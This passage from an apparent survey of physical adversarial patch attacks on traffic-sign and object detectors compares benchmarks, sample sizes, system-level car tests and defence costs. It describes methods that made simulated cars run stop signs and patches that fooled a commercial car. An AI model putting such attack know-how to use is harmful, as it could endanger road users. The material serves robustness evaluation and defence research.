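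Counting any reported object as a success may include detections that the adversarial pattern didn't cause. Detectors often mistook square patches for kites and round ones for doughnuts, so a bright shape on a wall may be enough to trigger a detection. Because APRICOT has no photographs of harmless patterns of the same shape, we can't tell how many successes the adversarial pattern caused.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) ran this kind of control in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They simulated adversarial decals on the roofs of vehicles seen from the air and repeated each test with an ordinary decal of the same size. Across four detectors, the adversarial decals succeeded in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases and the controls in 1.1% to 4.9%. Between half and nine tenths of the apparent success came from having any decal on the roof.

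Other tests have also found that patches lose much of their effect when printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) used two published attacks, DPatch and Robust DPatch, and found that printing removed at least three quarters of the effect on the detectors YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Pasted patches lowered YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, but printed ones lowered it only to 0.88. For Faster R-CNN, confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.77 with pasted patches and to 0.93 with printed ones.

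### Why small printed tests cannot rank attacks

If an attack succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an attack that succeeds in 40% of trials, the 95% margin of error is 9.6 points with 100 trials and 0.8 points with 14,651, the number of signs in the REAP benchmark. Comparing two attacks is harder because both results have sampling error. With 100 trials of each, the margin on the difference is nearly 14 points. A researcher would need at least 750 trials of each to distinguish a 45% success rate from a 40% one.

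These figures assume independent trials, but successive video frames of one patch are nearly the same picture. If a test has n frames in clips of m frames each, and the outcomes within a clip have correlation r, then

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If a test uses 1,000 frames from ten clips, and the correlation between frames in the same clip is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 20 frames. At a 40% attack success rate, the 95% margin of error is then 22 percentage points either way.

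Published tests are often much smaller than 100 trials. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a printed test of a defence on one speed-limit sign, photographed from four distances and classified by four networks. The defended networks were right in 12 of 16 cases and the undefended ones in 6. If all 16 cases were independent, two equally good methods would differ by this much about 7% of the time, but the cases share only four photographs, so the evidence is weaker than that.

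Shrestha and colleagues were more explicit about this limit. They printed one of their decals, applied it to two die-cast model vehicles and detected no effect in 24 pairs of photographs taken with and without it. The 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate was 13.3%, about what 21 failures in 21 trials would give. The success rate in simulation was 12.1%, which is below that bound, so the printed test can't distinguish a decal that works as simulated from one that doesn't work at all.

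*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that physical tests often present isolated successes and are too unsystematic to compare patches fairly. It proposes a laboratory protocol in which a digital screen shows each patch in front of a life-sized cardboard person under controlled lighting. This makes it easy to swap patches while everything else stays fixed. However, a screen emits its own light and needs no ink, so the test leaves out the losses from printing.

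### Simulating the whole scene

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, avoid photography altogether. They import attack patterns into CARLA, a driving simulator, and wrap them around virtual cars and pedestrians. For each attack they generate

3 objects × 10 weather conditions × 2 camera heights × 8 directions × 5 distances × 3 locations = 7,200 images.

The benchmark tests every attack, a clean version and a random-noise version on the same 7,200 combinations. Outdoor tests can't match conditions this closely, because the sun moves between photographs. The benchmark includes 23 attacks and 48 detectors, and Lian and colleagues ran more than 8,000 evaluations. Their main metric is recall, and they define attack success as the proportional loss of recall, so a drop from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

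Attacks on cars lowered detectors' average recall by up to 50%, and attacks on pedestrians by less than 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest that this is because the stronger car attacks cover the whole car body and account for its three-dimensional shape, while most pedestrian attacks are flat patches that work only from some angles. One car attack, ACTIVE, exceeded 70% success on some detectors, while other attacks did not reach 20%. Most attacks worked poorly against newer detectors such as the recent YOLO models. The detectors that were most accurate without an attack were not always the most robust.

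Attacks also did worse than their original papers had reported. Lian and colleagues give two possible reasons, newer detectors and more varied conditions, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. If newer detectors explain the drop, the original results may have been accurate for the models of their time, whereas if more varied conditions explain it, the original tests were too easy.

The 7,200 images are also less varied than their number implies, since they show only three objects in three places. Researchers can use them to rank two attacks precisely on those objects, but they are much weaker evidence of how the attacks would rank on a fourth car. The images are also simulated in CARLA, and only matched photographs can establish whether the ranking holds on a real street.

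### How REAP renders a patch

REAP keeps the real street and simulates only the patch. Hingun and colleagues took their photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes from around the world, and labelled 14,651 signs in 8,433 of them. For each sign they worked out how a patch on it would look to the camera:

1. Vistas marks which pixels belong to each sign. The software traces the outline of these pixels and fills in any dents, such as those left by a branch in front of the sign.
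2. It fits an ellipse to the outline to identify round signs. If the ellipse fits badly, it fits a polygon.
3. It compares this shape with the class that a neural network has assigned to the sign, and a person inspects the cases that disagree.
4. It picks four keypoints, which are corners for a polygon and the ends of the two axes for an ellipse. A triangle has only three corners, so for triangular signs the software uses a simpler transform.
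5. The four keypoints determine a perspective transform, which maps a flat drawing of the sign onto the sign in the photograph. The same transform puts the patch in place.

The software also adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast. Each pixel value P, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), becomes

P_relit = αP + β

where β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign and α is the distance from the 20th to the 80th percentile. Suppose that these percentiles are 0.1 and 0.6, as they might be for a sign in shade. Then α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, so black becomes 0.1, mid-grey 0.35 and white 0.6. The patch is now darker overall and has half its original contrast, which leaves less of the pattern for the detector to react to.

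If X is the original photograph, P the relit and transformed patch, and M a transformed mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, the final image is

X′ = M · P + (1 − M) · X

All these transforms have usable gradients. A white-box attacker can therefore optimise a patch through the rendering, and a defender can use the same code for adversarial training.

### Drawn signs and real signs

The first version of the benchmark, from 2022, sorted signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The 2023 revision calls it REAP-S and adds a main version with 100 classes. Hingun and colleagues compared REAP-S with a type of synthetic test common in earlier work. In that test, they drew one sign per class, placed it at random on a street photograph and rotated it by up to 15 degrees. They set the confidence thresholds so that each detector missed about the same share of unpatched signs in both tests. The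 table gives attack success rates in percent for patches made per class.

| Detector | 10×10 inches, drawn signs | 10×10 inches, REAP-S | Two 10×20 inches, drawn signs | Two 10×20 inches, REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 83.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9 | 5.1 | 98.8 | 53.6 |
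| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4 | 12.7 | 98.9 | 64.3 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6 | 0.1 | 52.7 | 4.3 |

The synthetic test overestimates the attack in every row. It can also mislead someone choosing a detector. With the small patch on drawn signs, adversarially trained YOLOF looks about as vulnerable as ordinary Faster R-CNN, but on real signs the attack succeeds only about a third as often against YOLOF as against Faster R-CNN.

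Hingun and colleagues go further and find no clear relationship between success rates on drawn and real signs, even in how the sign classes rank. Some pairs of classes do swap places. On Faster R-CNN, large rectangular signs were easier to attack than medium ones when drawn (84.8% against 50.8%) but harder when real (10.2% against 34.0%). For the small patch, however, the drawn and real rankings agree better than this conclusion suggests. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, works out at about 0.87 for Faster R-CNN and 0.85 for YOLOF.

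The synthetic test has a bigger fault, which is that many of its scores hit the maximum. On YOLOF, the attack success rate is 100% on drawn signs for seven of the 11 classes, but ranges from 25.4% to 89.0% for the same seven in real photographs. Researchers can use the drawn signs to identify the classes that are hard to attack, but not to compare the rest.

### How much of the gap is lighting?

Hingun and colleagues removed or simplified parts of the rendering one at a time to find out which ones matter. With the full rendering, mAP under attack was 53.2 for Faster R-CNN and 47.4 for YOLOF. Without relighting, patches stayed at full contrast and did much more damage, lowering mAP to 39.3 and 30.6. Replacing the perspective transform with simple moving and scaling lowered mAP only to 49.9 and 46.0.

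Leaving out the relighting reportedly raises the attack success rate by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF. The gaps between drawn and real signs were 34 and 50 points, so lighting accounts for a little under half. Much of the rest may come from variety among real signs, which differ within a class in size, wear and how much of them the camera can see. In the synthetic test, the attacker optimises the patch on the same drawing used for testing, and only the background and position change.

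Shrestha and colleagues found that the success of an attack depended less on lighting than on camera angle. In their simulated tests of a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image, success fell from 28.9% when the camera was almost directly overhead to zero beyond 60 degrees. It varied only between 10.8% and 17.4% with the time of day. This result is compatible with the finding on lighting because Hingun and colleagues measured the error a tester makes by ignoring the light in a photograph, whereas Shrestha and colleagues measured how much the attack varies when the light really changes and the rendering accounts for it. A benchmark can therefore need accurate relighting even if changes in daylight have little effect on an attack's success.

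### Checking rendered patches against photographs

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) try to show how one patch on one real object performs as a camera moves around it, which neither REAP nor a simulator does. They photograph a real scene from many positions and reconstruct it in three dimensions with Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs. They then attach the patch to an object in the reconstruction and render the result from any viewpoint.

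They also checked their renderings by comparing attack success rates, which matter more than visual similarity. In seven scenes they attached the printed patch to the real object, took about 300 photographs per scene, and rendered the reconstruction from the same camera positions. They also pasted the patch into the renderings as a flat shape, warped to fit the viewpoint. The table gives success rates in percent for targeted attacks on an image classifier.

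| Distance (m) | Viewing angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
| 1–3 | Under 15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1–3 | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
| 1–3 | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| Over 3 | Under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
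| Over 3 | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 51.72 | 45.96 |

In REAP, the simpler test always overestimated the attack. Here, pasting the patch greatly overestimates the attack in close, oblique views but underestimates it in frontal ones, so no single correction factor could fix both errors.

Yuan and Zhang report that AdvScene agrees with the photographs to within 0.7 points overall, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that figure. The average absolute error over the eight groups is about 6 points for AdvScene and 19 for pasting. AdvScene also clearly overestimates attack success beyond 3 metres. Yuan and Zhang rely on it mainly at shorter distances, but the longer distances are what matter for a traffic camera. The validation used a single classifier, so it would be worth repeating with detectors.

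### Are patches a smaller threat than believed?

Hingun and colleagues conclude from REAP that patch attacks on road signs are less effective than researchers had thought. Some summary sentences in their paper understate the attacks' effect compared with their tables. In the conclusion, they write that a clearly visible patch fools an undefended detector on less than 28% of signs, but the tables give 28.0% to 39.2% for the smallest patch on REAP-S. They also write that this patch raises the share of missed signs on REAP-S by 8 to 12 percentage points, but the tables show 23 to 32. The text and tables agree on the 100-class version, where the rise is 11 to 18 points.

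Patch size matters more than these discrepancies. REAP-S treats a stop sign as about 36 inches across, so a 10-by-10-inch patch covers 9% of it and two 10-by-20-inch patches cover 37%. The larger pair succeeds on more than 80% of signs against every undefended detector. Hingun and colleagues note that well-known earlier attacks on stop signs used patches of about this size, so REAP is consistent with those results. They argue that such large patches may be less of a threat because they draw attention. That is reasonable for a sign that people inspect regularly, but a patch could cause an accident before anyone removes it. Only a system-level test can show whether missing a sign in a few frames would cause an accident, because that depends on the rest of the vehicle's software.

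The low success rates for small patches also depend on the choice of attack. The main results use DPatch with one optimiser, PGD, because it performed consistently well against the adversarially trained detectors. On ordinary YOLOF, the RP2 attack with the Adam optimiser succeeded in 48.0% of cases, compared with 38.9% for the attack in the main table. For five-sided signs, four combinations of attack and optimiser had success rates of 81.4%, 84.3%, 77.1% and 41.4%, and the main table uses the last. The thousands of signs in REAP-S share only 11 patches per detector and size, so one unlucky optimisation run can lower the success rate for a whole class of signs. Correcting this would require repeated optimisation runs rather than more signs.

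The attacker in these tests also had few example images. Hingun and colleagues provided 50 per class on REAP-S and five per class on the 100-class version, to keep enough signs for testing. A real attacker could photograph thousands, and Hingun and colleagues accept that more images might help. Shrestha and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit could be limited. On 24 overhead images, a printable decal optimised separately for each image succeeded every time, while a single decal for all vehicles succeeded in 41.7% of cases. Removing the printing constraints raised the single decal's success rate only to 58.3%. The single decal was optimised on 855 examples, and a similar one did only slightly better on its own training examples than on new ones. The main difficulty seems to be that one pattern must work everywhere, and more examples would not change that.

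Hingun and colleagues checked the realism of their rendered patches by photographing 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a patch, and comparing the 44 real patches with rendered ones. The chosen relighting method left an average pixel error of 0.110, or about 28 on the scale of 0 to 255. That is three and a half times the usual perturbation budget for digital attacks, although patches are built to survive cruder changes. The check compared only positions and colours, so it doesn't establish that a detector would respond to real and rendered patches in the same way.

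*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its attack, AdvAD, still works after the patch is printed and used in real scenes. However, one of its two physical tests consists of printing a whole picture with the patch already in it and photographing the print. The patch and its surroundings then share the same paper and light, which removes much of the difficulty of a physical attack.

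*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) also found that patches keep working after printing, but the more effective of its two configurations changed. The one labelled OFF was more effective in digital tests, while the one labelled ON was generally more effective in aerial videos of three real cars. The ranking of defences can also change. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, several defences overtook one called PAD once the patches were printed.

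The evidence suggests that small patches meant to work on every sign of a type succeed far less often on realistic images than on drawn signs. The size of that reduction is uncertain because REAP used only a few attacks and gave them few examples. These results are too narrow to show that patches in general are a small threat.

### A detector that did better under attack

On the 100-class version of REAP, DINO with adversarial training missed 9.4% of signs without a patch, but only 1.8% with the small patch and 3.6% with the largest. Its mAP also rose from 74.2 to 80.6 with the small patch. This is odd because the patches are meant to hinder detection. Hingun and colleagues guess that the detector overfitted to some adversarial patches.

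The detector may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. Hingun and colleagues put patches on signs during adversarial training, so a colourful square would usually have a sign around it. The detector could then find patched signs more easily than plain ones without having learned to ignore the patch.

They looked for other explanations by trying stronger and different attacks. Patches computed for each individual sign succeeded in only 2.7% of cases on REAP-S, and patches made for other detectors in at most 0.4%. When they covered the whole sign, every other detector failed on more than 99% of signs, but adversarially trained DINO still got about a third right. It recognised nearly all the small diamonds and almost none of the large ones, so it was apparently relying on the outline and guessing the size. REAP-S defines classes by shape and size, so a detector can often do well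 there without reading the sign. On the 100-class version, where many signs share an outline, covering the whole sign succeeded in 78% of cases.

Reliance on outline explains why a covered sign can still score as correct, but it takes the guess about overfitting to explain why a partly covered sign is easier to find than a clean one. Hingun and colleagues also consider that the attack may simply have failed to find a good patch. Shrestha and colleagues give an example of such a failure. Their first attack on a segmentation model with a Swin-T backbone, the same type of network that DINO uses here, succeeded in 0.5% of cases, barely more than an ordinary decal, because the optimisation had diverged. After they changed the loss and the patch representation, success rose to 5.9%. That model had no defence, so the example is only a warning that something similar could have happened here.

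Putting patches on walls, vans and empty poles could test the overfitting explanation. If the detector treats patches as evidence of signs, it should report signs that aren't there. REAP puts patches only on real signs, so this fault would raise a detector's score.

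## Practical attackers, whole systems and practical defences

A test is realistic if it resembles the physical scene, and practical if it concerns an attack that someone would plausibly carry out, that would do harm, and that a defender could feasibly prevent. A benchmark can have either quality without the other, as two tests of a stop sign show. In the first, software renders an optimised patch on a photographed sign with the right light and perspective. This is realistic, but it is impractical when the patch covers more than a third of the sign, as REAP's larger patches do, because an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign. In the second, the tester paints a flat grey shape over the sign in a photograph and checks whether the car would still stop. The picture looks fake, but the test is practical because it represents a covered or missing sign, which any vandal can produce.

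### What a plausible attacker would do

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that a threat model should start from an attacker's motives and means. They found that well over fifty papers instead used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small budget. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get it past a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. A small pixel budget rules out most of what these attackers would try.

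Their best-known example is the stop sign. Making an adversarial sticker takes expertise, and the sticker may not fool the car's actual detector, whereas anyone can knock a sign over so that no detector finds it. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down. The comparison slightly understates the sticker's advantage, since people notice and report a fallen sign, while a patch that affects only machines might stay in place longer. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an inconspicuous attack can have advantages, but point out that an attacker who can't make one may still succeed with an obvious one.

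They also tried crude attacks on Madry and colleagues' model for classifying handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget. When they ignored the budget and changed only background pixels, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six queries and without gradients. Both attacks leave the digit easy to read.

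In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which its deep-learning detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike the training data. A small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

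Their explanation is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that a deployed model is usually only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and the first ones block attackers who send many queries. Research papers rarely consider the cost of an attack. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money. Attack papers usually count queries instead. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) argues that queries should not all count equally, because one that the system recognises as malicious triggers further checks.

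The evidence about gradients is weaker than the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper suggests, and they say that they can't prove their claim yet. An attack that made the phishing detector misclassify a page with high confidence would not appear among the pages it was uncertain about, and an incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed. Still, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

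### Why test the worst case anyway?

The main reply is that testers use gradients to find weaknesses quickly, and attackers may find the same weaknesses by simpler methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best ones. This attacker computes no gradients but can still exploit a weakness that a gradient attack would have revealed. One skilled person can also design and publish an adversarial patch that anybody with a printer can use. Defenders who wait for recorded incidents will start work only after the harm has begun.

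Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, makes a related argument in a section giving his own view. He thinks the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and whether many models share them. FGSM matters by this standard because it finds errors predictably. He also defends research on small changes to inputs as basic science that may later help with security.

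The strength of the reply depends on whether the worst-case test and the simple attack exploit the same weakness. In the digit model they exploited different ones, since it resisted small changes but failed when someone drew a line on the image. The reply therefore justifies searching hard for a plausible attacker's worst attack, but not endlessly refining a score against an implausible attacker.

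### From a missed detection to a missed stop

A driving system acts on detections from successive frames, which a tracker links into objects. The tracker typically starts a track when a sign appears in several consecutive frames and deletes it when the sign is missing from several. A planner then decides where the car should stop, and a controller applies the brakes. Hiding a sign in half the frames may therefore not change what the car does. Hiding it in every frame is also useless if the car has already begun to stop or is too close to the sign to stop in time.

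Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much of an attack's success survives these stages. They printed stop signs with patches from three published attack methods, placed them at the roadside, and filmed them from distances of 4 to 45 metres. They recorded how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In a simulator, they then drove a car with a standard tracker and a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system towards a stop sign, dropping detections at random at the measured rates. For each detector and attack, they did ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

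The attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaged over the distance ranges, but the car never crossed the stop line. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to stop. With one of the patches, the detector YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car was tracking the sign before it had to brake.

The contrast between 71.2% and zero is less striking than it looks. YOLOv2 missed the patched sign in 71.2% of frames, but 55.5 of those percentage points come from distances beyond 20 metres, where it didn't detect the clean sign either. The patch reduced detections by only about 14% relative to the clean sign. An attack success rate that excluded signs missed without a patch would have avoided this problem.

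The zero also depends on how hard the car brakes. A car at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

At 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), a car needs about 20 metres to stop with hard braking at 6 m/s² and 36 metres with gentler braking at 3.4 m/s². A car that brakes gently has to detect a stop sign from further away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. Wang and colleagues tested one attack on YOLOv5 at this speed with three tracker settings. The car always stopped with hard braking, but with gentle braking it ran the sign in up to 50% of runs. Across all six combinations of braking rate and tracker setting, it ran the sign in 18% of runs on average. In separate tests, an existing adversarial T-shirt led to collisions with pedestrians in about 47% of runs.

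Dropping detections independently may also make the car look safer than it is. If a tracker deletes a sign after six missed frames in a row, and the detector misses each frame independently with probability 60%, the chance of missing any given six frames in a row is 4.7%. On a real road, missed frames tend to cluster, so long gaps are more likely.

Wang and colleagues then designed patches for the whole system. Earlier attackers had optimised their patches for all sign sizes equally, but a car that approaches at constant speed sees the sign at small sizes for much longer. If L is the sign's real width, f the camera's focal length and D the distance, the sign's width in the image is s = Lf/D. With η frames per second,

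frames per unit of image width = ηLf / (vs²)

They weighted the sizes accordingly and used only distances at which detecting the sign could still affect whether the car stopped in time. Averaged over six combinations of detector and speed, the share of runs in which the car failed to stop rose from zero to about 70%. These were white-box attacks on a simulated car, so the results don't measure the risk on a real road, but they do show that the original patches had failed partly because their designers optimised for the wrong distances. A per-frame score had counted hidden signs as successes even when hiding them made no difference to whether the car stopped.

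### Printed patches on four commercial cars

Several of the same researchers next tested real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used four recent models from major brands. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, giving five functions to attack. They tested each function against three attack methods, with patches computed on each of two publicly available detectors, for a total of 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove the car past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

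Only two of the 30 combinations worked, though they did so every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other research detectors. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found a similar gap with commercial cloud services. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), had reported consistent success against a commercial car in real driving conditions, but success on one car is weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

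Both successful combinations hid stop signs from the same car, so the average of 6.67% is misleadingly low for an owner of that car. Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturer. These results support worst-case testing, because the patches were made with published methods and public detectors, without access to the car's software.

Three failures in three runs are still compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The low speed also made hiding a sign harder. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so it has many more chances to detect the sign. The tests did not include braking.

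Wang and colleagues suspected that memory was one reason for the failures. To check, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign after 60 seconds. With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants to create a false sign needs to succeed only once. If p₁ to pₘ are the success rates in m successive intervals, then

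hiding succeeds with probability p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ

faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ)

If an attack has a 50% success rate in each of five intervals, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and faking one succeeds 97% of the time, though both average 50% over frames. When Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to printed attacks on research detectors, the success rate of one white-box hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. A more elaborate pattern for creating false signs had raised the frame average by 22 points, but with memory included it raised success only from 98.2% to 100%. A benchmark that averages over frames can therefore reward work on an attack that was already good enough.

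The formulas treat the intervals as independent, so they probably underestimate how well hiding attacks work, because a patch that works at one distance is likely to work at the next. Memory also does not explain which cars resisted, since the one car that the attacks fooled had a memory, while the car without one resisted all six attacks on it. Differences between the cars' detectors must have mattered too.

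### Stop-sign confidence on a small research car

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, tested patches that look like ordinary pictures. They adjusted the input to an image generator until the resulting picture lowered a detector's confidence in stop signs. They stuck printed patches on a stop sign in front of a QCar, a small research vehicle, and averaged the detector's confidence over 15 seconds with the car and sign stationary. They also tried plain white and black squares of the same sizes. The table gives the change in confidence for the largest patches, averaged over three positions on the sign. The last three columns are for patches that started from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear.

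| Distance (m) | Confidence without patch | White | Black | Peacock | Dog | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.36 |
| 0.38 | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Over the five distances, the optimised patches lowered confidence by an average of 0.17 and the plain squares by 0.15, so most of the effect may come from covering part of the sign. D'Urso and colleagues acknowledge that the optimised patches' advantage is inconsistent and recommend controls like the plain squares for all physical tests.

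They also write that the loss of confidence can significantly affect a vehicle's navigation, but the experiment didn't test this. At 0.30 metres the peacock patch lowered average confidence to 0.42. Every frame might have scored 0.42, or half might have scored 0.84 and the other half zero. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the car would miss the sign in every frame in the first case and see it in half the frames in the second. With a threshold of 0.3, it would see the sign in every frame in the first case and in half the frames in the second. We can't tell from the average alone whether a tracker would lose the sign.

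The patches' effect also depends on distance. A moving car would first pass through the range where they do almost nothing, so a system that stored earlier detections would have registered the sign before the patches began to work. D'Urso and colleagues plan to connect the detector to the brakes and measure the error in where the car stops, which would test this directly.

### What a defence costs

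A car camera that records 30 frames per second delivers one every 1000/30 ≈ 33 milliseconds. If the detector needs 22 ms per frame, and tracking and planning together need 6 ms, a defence has 5 ms left. A defence that takes 15 ms would raise the total to 43 ms, and the car could process only 23 frames per second. A second processor could restore the full rate by working on different frames at the same time, but each decision would still come 15 ms later than without the defence.

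Some defences need far more time. Running the detector on eight altered copies of every frame raises the total to 182 ms, or 5.5 frames per second. At 35 mph, the car travels an extra 2.4 metres before it reacts. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, roughly 900 times the whole time budget. Even without a defence, computing power on a vehicle may be scarce. D'Urso and colleagues optimised their patches on a medium-sized version of YOLOv5 but ran the smallest version on the car because it needed less computation.

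False alarms can be a bigger obstacle than delay, because real attacks are rare. Suppose one sign in 100,000 carries an adversarial patch, and a defence flags 90% of patched signs and 1% of clean ones. Among a million signs, it will raise nine correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If the defence blanks out the suspicious area, it may remove thousands of clean signs to recover nine patched ones. If it warns the driver instead, the driver will soon learn to ignore the warnings.

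A defence can also lower ordinary accuracy, which Gilmer and colleagues regard as a security cost. Their simplest attacker changes nothing and just hopes for an input that the model gets wrong. A defence that makes more mistakes on clean images helps this attacker. If all errors are equally costly, a defence is worthwhile only when the share of inputs under attack exceeds

break-even share = accuracy lost on clean inputs / (accuracy lost on clean inputs + accuracy gained under attack)

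A defence that loses 5 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 45 under attack improves overall accuracy only if more than 10% of inputs are attacks. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defence needed attackers to be present at least 7.1% of the time to break even. That figure relied on a ten-step attack, and a stronger one would raise it. But errors under attack may do more damage than ordinary ones because the attacker can choose when they happen, and this would lower the share of attacks needed to break even. Goodfellow considers it unrealistic to assume that attackers are always present or never present.

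If a benchmark doesn't measure how much a defence slows a system or reduces its accuracy on clean inputs, designers can raise their scores with defences that are too slow or inaccurate for real use. Such a defence can even make a system more vulnerable. Suppose that a car has one second to detect a stop sign, one detection is enough, and an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames. At 30 frames per second, if frames are independent, the chance of missing the sign in every frame is 0.9³⁰, or 4%. A defence that reduces the hidden share to 60% but needs half a second per frame lets the car check only two frames, and the chance of missing the sign in both is 0.6², or 36%. The benchmark would record a rise in accuracy from 10% to 40%, although the car became about eight times as likely to miss the sign. Similarity between frames would shrink the undefended car's advantage, but a per-frame score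 could not show whether it still had one.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss cheap defences because they don't stop the strongest attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. The acceptable delay also depends on the task. A company that checks uploaded photographs overnight could use a defence that would be far too slow for a car.

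## Variety of attacks in patch-defence benchmarks

A defence may be fast enough for use in a car but recognise only the patches its designers had. Whether it works on other patches depends on the features it uses to detect them. A benchmark can test this only if its patches vary in those features.

### How patch defences work

Most patch defences process the image before the detector does, trying to find the patch and cover or repair it. Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, then removes them. NAPGuard trains a second object detector that draws boxes around patches. According to *NAPGuard* (2024), this detector learns to emphasise the features that make a patch adversarial, and during inference it suppresses those that make the patch look natural. Adyolo adds "patch" as an extra class to the detector YOLOv2, so a single network finds both people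 and patches. All three learn from example patches, and they may learn only features that other patches don't share.

Other defences look for a trait that their designers expect every patch to have. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, Jedi for regions with high entropy (pixel values that are hard to predict), and Zmask for unusually strong activations inside the network. These defences can miss a patch that lacks the trait and can mistake a busy background for a patch.

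Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, designed a defence that needs no example patches. It uses two cues. The first is that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. PAD slides a window over the image and measures the mutual information between each window A and its neighbour B:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A) is the entropy of A, and H(A|B) is the entropy that remains once B is known. The second cue is image quality. PAD resaves the image at several JPEG quality levels and measures how much each pixel changes. A region last saved at quality 60 changes least when PAD resaves it at about 60, so a patch with a different compression history from the rest of the photograph stands out. PAD combines the two cues, uses SAM, a general-purpose segmentation network, to find the patch's exact outline, and paints the patch black.

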